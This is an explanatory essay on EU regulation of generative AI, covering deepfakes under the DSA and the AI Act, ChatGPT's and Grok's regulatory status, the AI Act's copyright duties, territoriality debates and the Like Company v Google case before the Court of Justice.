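| Grok makes the video and the user keeps it | xAI | Under the AI Act, the provider must mark output as AI-generated | Whether the DSA also applies, because Grok is part of X |
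| The user posts it on X | X | The DSA's rules on illegal content, terms of use and systemic risks | How far X should go with a lawful video |
| A political party posts it | The party and X | As above, and under the AI Act the party must disclose the deepfake | How prominent the notice must be when the satire is obvious |

The law is clearest once someone has posted the video. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* stresses that the DSA helps against deepfakes only when people share them on a platform. Even then, X does not have to delete a lawful deepfake. The DSA mentions "prominent markings" as a way for very large platforms to reduce the risk from deceptive media. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, reads this as a preference for labels over removal.

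The law protects users least when an AI model refuses to generate content. If X deleted a user's satirical video, the user could demand reasons, complain and go to a dispute settlement body, but those rights probably do not apply if Grok refuses to make the video, because the user has not supplied any content for X to restrict. In both cases, the satire is missing from the debate. Few people would call one refusal censorship, but more might if a chatbot refused all jokes about one party.

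Grok's integration into X makes this harder still, because users can tag Grok's account in a post and get a public reply, so the output may appear on X without anyone choosing to upload it. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that X and xAI belong to the same entity, while EU law treats the platform and the AI system separately. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) calls the result a structural gap in which the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok.

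One possible link is Article 34 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their service and its "related systems". According to CREATe (2026), a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, whether the DSA can be used against the making of sexual images, and not only their spread, depends partly on whether Grok is such a system. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok on X over fake nude pictures of real people, as the digital rights network EDRi (2026) reported.

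### ChatGPT under the DSA

In the interview, Quintais said the Commission would probably designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in 2026, which would bring it partly under the DSA. The Commission did so on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and elections.

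Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, well above the DSA's designation threshold of 45 million. However, most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without any web search, and it is still unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system of the search engine, as others argue for Grok and X. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would go further and classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform.

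A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network. The same kind of model can therefore face different rules depending on where a company deploys it. The Vidi project aims to study much the same uncertainty.

The designation should also help the project's empirical work. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The reCreating Europe team lacked that kind of access to YouTube.

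### Stronger or lighter rules

Some critics think the EU does far too little. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members were live on the sites. Other cases involved pages that linked a member's profile to an app for making such images, or search results for content that was no longer there.

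The brief identifies a weakness in the DSA. The law's strictest duties apply to the largest services, but most of this material is on small, often offshore sites, and victims have to find and report it themselves. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to intervene earlier, with duties for app stores, payment providers and web hosts, and full enforcement of the EU's ban on "nudifier" apps, which applies from 2 December 2026. Quintais's worry about over-blocking has much less force here than for parody, because a sexual image made without the person's consent has little claim to protection as speech.

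Quintais remains wary of stronger copyright enforcement. In the abstract of a 2026 article on pirated football broadcasts, listed by IViR, he and M. Aznar accept that recent enforcement methods have become more effective, but warn that they may be disproportionate and leave more of the policing to private companies.

Others think the EU has already gone too far. Mike Masnick of the American technology blog Techdirt argued in August 2026 that the AI Act targets a threat that never really materialised. He was writing about the watermarks that Anthropic had begun adding to its chatbot's text to comply with the Act, and he expects the burden to fall mostly on people who use AI properly. His claim about the threat is hard to sustain for sexual deepfakes, given the findings on members of parliament. It is more plausible for ordinary text, where a label shows that someone used AI but not whether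 they misused it.

A separate proposal would give people a right over their own likeness. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries cautious about EU-level protection from deepfakes*, reported that several governments preferred to rely on existing civil, criminal and privacy law. Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* objects that both bills, like copyright, make control over deepfakes something that can be licensed and sold, an approach it considers better suited to a market than to protecting people.

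AlgoSoc's website lists an item of 23 October 2026, "Socialists push for EU law on deepfakes", under Quintais's name. The headline reads like a news story, so he may well have been a source for the article rather than its author. The listing doesn't show whether he supports such a law.

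## Copyright and the EU AI Act

When Quintais first wrote about AI, the main copyright question was who, if anyone, owned what it produced. In a 2020 report for the European Commission, he, Hugenholtz, Gervais and others studied whether European copyright and patent law protects what people make with the help of AI, looking closely at journalism, meteorology and drug research. They concluded that the law did not need to change yet.

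His 2021 article with Hugenholtz works out the copyright half in detail. EU law protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. From the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, the two derived four questions to ask about an output:

1. Does it belong to the literary, scientific or artistic domain?
2. Did human intellectual effort go into it?
3. Did a person make free and creative choices along the way?
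4. Do those choices show in the result?

Most disputes will probably depend on the third question. Hugenholtz and Quintais divide the making of a work into conception, execution and redaction, or roughly planning it, producing it, and selecting and editing the result. A machine may do nearly all of the execution, but a person can still be creative before and after. A designer who plans an image in detail, generates fifty versions and reworks the best one probably has a copyright, while someone who types "cat in a hat" and keeps the first picture probably doesn't. Authors don't have to foresee the exact result as long as it stays within what they generally intended. Image generators have since made that last point harder to apply, because a short prompt leaves most of the visible detail to the model.

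### The 2023 post on the draft Act

Copyright entered the AI Act late, through the European Parliament's version of the bill. On 9 May 2023, two days before an expected vote, Quintais analysed a leaked draft on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Article 28b of the draft would have required providers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

He thought nobody could comply with this if it meant an itemised list. Almost any photograph or paragraph is original enough for copyright, no register of works exists, ownership can differ between countries, and the available data on it is poor. He instead suggested a duty to make best efforts, aimed at letting rights holders see the datasets so they could opt out.

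The draft also required safeguards against illegal outputs, which reminded Quintais of upload filters. He showed how ChatGPT, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion responded to requests for an exact copy of Mickey Mouse, and concluded that the tools already seemed to filter for copyright, with varying success. He wanted the Act to make clear that such filters must leave room for parody, quotation and pastiche.

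Lawmakers largely met his first objection. The final Act requires a summary of all training content, copyrighted or not, which according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. The Act's copyright duties do not include the safeguards clause, so they do not address his concern about parody.

### What Article 53 requires

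The Act has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes, and Quintais called it "a challenging and tedious read" even for a highly motivated academic. His 2025 article focuses on the Act's two copyright duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy, which must in particular cover identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Article 53(1)(d) requires a sufficiently detailed summary of training content that follows a template from the Commission's AI Office.

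It is unclear how much the first duty requires of a provider. The provider might have to comply with copyright law, make a proper effort to do so, or only have a document called a copyright policy. Quintais thinks the duty requires at most an effort, and that requiring only the document would be unsatisfactory.

The summary does not have to list individual works. A provider can name its main data collections and describe the rest in prose, without revealing trade secrets. A rights holder could still use the summary to find out whether the mining was linked to the EU, whether the provider had lawful access to the sources, and whether an opt-out was in place when the crawler visited.

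Quintais's broader criticism is that the Act "does not mix well with copyright law". The Act works like product-safety law, in which a public authority checks that companies meet general requirements before and after they sell a product. Copyright is mostly a private right, which its owner enforces in court. If a provider ignores a photographer's opt-out, she can complain to the AI Office, but she cannot sue under the Act and receives no share of any fine.

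The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Rights holders may have stronger remedies under ordinary copyright law. The largest risk for AI companies in the United States may be statutory damages, but Quintais thinks that in the EU it is an injunction, which could conceivably take an infringing model off the market or even lead to its destruction. A court could also order a company to remove the effects of improperly used data from a model, though he cautions that methods for doing this were undeveloped when he wrote.

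### Compliance with one law as evidence under the other

Providers can show compliance with Article 53 by following a harmonised European standard once one exists, relying on a code of practice until then, or persuading the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

Quintais expects a "regulatory spill-over" from the Act into copyright cases. If the Commission accepts that a provider has met its duties under the Act, a court will probably presume that the provider also had lawful access and respected opt-outs, as the exception for commercial mining requires. A breach of the Act does not so easily imply infringement, since a provider might publish a summary with too little detail without having used any work unlawfully. Still, he thinks a breach could help rights holders build an infringement case.

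The prediction is sensible, but it may give the Commission's approval too much weight. According to the recitals, the Act does not affect copyright enforcement, and the AI Office is not supposed to check training data work by work. A judge could reasonably find that a well-designed policy failed in a particular case.

### Dataset makers and the LAION case

The AI Act's copyright duties fall on model providers, but much of the copying happens earlier. Common Crawl collects web pages on a huge scale. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets made up mostly of image links and descriptions, which the developers of Stable Diffusion used for training. Neither organisation is a model provider when it does this, so neither has to adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of training content. Both must still follow copyright law when they mine protected works.

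The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Germany over the use of one of his pictures, and in September 2024 the Hamburg District Court ruled for LAION at first instance. The court treated LAION as a research organisation, so its mining fell under the exception for scientific research, where opt-outs have no effect. In his 2023 post, Quintais had noted that the company behind Stable Diffusion apparently paid LAION to produce a dataset. A commercial developer could therefore benefit from copying that rights holders could not prevent. Quintais thought at least part of the developer's own mining would probably fall under the commercial exception, where opt-outs do count.

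The gap also makes it harder for model providers to fulfil their duty, because a provider that downloads a finished dataset cannot easily honour an opt-out that the dataset's maker ignored.

### When an opt-out is machine-readable

The Hamburg court also remarked, without needing to decide this, that an ordinary-language reservation in a website's terms of use could be a valid opt-out. Quintais disagrees, because the 2019 Copyright Directive calls for machine-readable means for works on the open web. In his view, terms of use count only if they also meet format and metadata requirements. By this standard, most of the public declarations that collective management organisations and record companies have made to opt out their whole catalogues are legally ineffective, though they may be useful as political signals.

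Current language models can read terms of use, which weakens the technical side of this argument. His stronger argument is that the AI Act pushes towards common standards. A crawler that visits billions of pages needs a signal in a predictable place and format, and a rights holder needs to know that one signal will work for every crawler. Private tools can operate at a large scale. By late April 2023, one service reported that it had removed more than a billion artworks from the training set for a version of Stable Diffusion. But a creator would have to repeat the process for each developer. Quintais expects the Act to lead to something more general, possibly linked to a public registry.

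A standard would leave other questions open, such as whether an opt-out applies to a work or separately to each copy of it. If a novelist blocks crawlers on her website but a newspaper publishes a chapter on a web page that allows them, a developer could argue that the newspaper's copy is available for mining.

### A model trained outside the EU

The largest dispute in the 2025 article concerns recital 106. Under this recital, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect EU opt-outs, wherever the copying for training took place. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under laxer copyright laws.

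Suppose an American company trains a model in Virginia and then offers it in France. In the first version, its crawlers run in the United States and collect only pages on American servers, including some by French authors who have opted out.

Quintais thinks the company has not infringed EU copyright. Under the principle of territoriality, each country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country, and the company made all its copies in the United States. Offering the finished model in France involves no further mining. Recital 106 cannot change this, because recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create duties. At most, the company would breach the AI Act. He finds even that odd, because the company would face a penalty for failing to respect copyright law when it had complied with all the copyright law that applied.

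Malte Stieper and Michael Denga rely on the AI Act to reach the opposite result. Companies must meet the EU's product rules to sell there, and Stieper and Denga treat respect for EU copyright as one of those rules, so the copyright directives in effect bind companies abroad. They also argue that providers can avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Quintais responds, "Color me skeptical," and points out that Stieper and Denga themselves accept that offering a model in the EU does not turn foreign copying into a domestic act.

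Eleonora Rosati instead starts from copyright law. Drawing on cases about where an infringement took place, she argues that copying functionally essential to a model is part of one larger process. If that process ends with people using the model in the EU, EU law may apply to all of it. Quintais replies that both copyright law and the AI Act treat text and data mining and the release of a model as separate acts with separate rules.

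Quintais's argument on copyright infringement is stronger than Rosati's, because her approach would let almost any country apply its own law to training anywhere, as long as people in that country could use the model. His case on the AI Act is weaker. The Act binds foreign providers through its main text, not just a recital, and Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law without limiting that policy to copying in Europe. Stieper and Denga's reading also fits the lawmakers' purpose better. Quintais doesn't deny this, but says his objection is about what the law is, not whether the rule would be desirable.

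In a second version of the example, the company still trains in Virginia, but its crawlers also collect pages from servers in the Netherlands. Alexander Peukert takes a middle position, in which the AI Act's copyright duty depends on whether the provider scraped websites on servers in the EU. This company did, so it must respect the opt-outs on those pages. Quintais agrees with the result but thinks ordinary territoriality already leads to it, since scraping in the EU gives the copying a clear link to EU territory. Rosati, Stieper and Denga would apply EU rules in both versions, so they too would protect the French authors.

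The location of a server is a rather arbitrary test, however. Many websites keep copies in several countries and send each visitor the nearest one, so a crawler in Virginia may collect a Dutch newspaper without contacting a Dutch server. The company could also buy the pages from a dataset maker, which would then be responsible for the scraping under EU copyright law but have no duties under the AI Act.

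### The Code of Practice

Quintais's preferred solution is for companies to agree to the wider rule. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its second draft would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to check whether the makers of third-party datasets had respected opt-outs, even for mining outside the EU, and to take reasonable steps to keep their crawlers away from pirate sites. He calls this approach "voluntary extraterritoriality". A company that has promised to follow EU standards everywhere cannot complain that the EU is imposing its copyright law on foreign territory.

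Quintais took part in the plenary discussions on the Code as an independent expert, and the Lisbon Council funded his project on territoriality.

Providers have an incentive to sign the Code, since the Commission must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. But those commitments bind only the providers that sign, and their value depends on the final text. The Code changed after the draft that Quintais discussed, and the final version was published in July 2025.

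Four months later he was more critical. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) found significant omissions and misstatements in the Code, some of which could leave a company that relied on the Code in breach of the Act. They also found contradictions within the Act, and between the Act, other laws and the Commission's guidelines. In their view, the Act's definition of who owes the duties may create loopholes for non-commercial, open-source and fine-tuned models.

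Quintais's earlier article helps explain the first two. A research group that releases a model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market, and would then owe neither a policy nor a summary. If a company later commercialises the model, the Act applies, but the company may have no record of the original training data. Open-source developers owe both copyright duties, whatever the size of the model, but they are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties, so a business that builds on their work may know little about it.

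Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, Commission guidance of July 2025 narrows the cases in which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A start-up could therefore fine-tune a large model on thousands of recent novels, stay far below the threshold and publish nothing about them. Copyright law would still apply to the copying, but the novelists would struggle to find out about it.

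### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice (CJEU) could have settled several of these questions. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. It claims that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

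Quintais wanted the Court to be careful. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), a group of five that included Quintais and Peukert, called the facts of the case murky and warned that a ruling could have far-reaching effects. They feared that a rash decision would push Europe towards a licensing economy, in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service while creators still lack control and a fair share of the revenue. This is close to Quintais's own finding that licensing deals had not visibly raised creators' pay.

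Advocate General Maciej Szpunar was similarly cautious about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, he called the training questions hypothetical and advised the Court not to answer them. The press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publishers' right covers.

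Szpunar discussed training anyway, including whether EU law can protect works against training abroad, but warned that some of these views were provisional. He accepted that training involves copying and saw nothing in the three-step test to stop the mining exception from covering it. Quintais took broadly the same view in 2025, disagreeing with scholars who say that training a generative model is not mining.

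Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini retrieves articles from the web and bases its reply on them. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that this can infringe press rights when the answer follows an article's wording so closely that readers can skip the original, or when the system gets past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use. Reuters, in *Setback for Google* (2026), reported this part of the opinion as a defeat for the company.

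The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel objects to the opinion's economic assumptions. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he counted 34 about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, which he says no competition authority has found. If he is right, publishers could win the case and still earn little from it, much as Quintais fears for individual creators who opt out of training.

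Quintais published his "First Reflections" on the opinion the same day on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, according to IViR. The opinion does not bind the Court, which usually gives judgment some months later. If the judges follow Szpunar and decline to answer the questions on training, they will leave the dispute over recital 106 to a later case.
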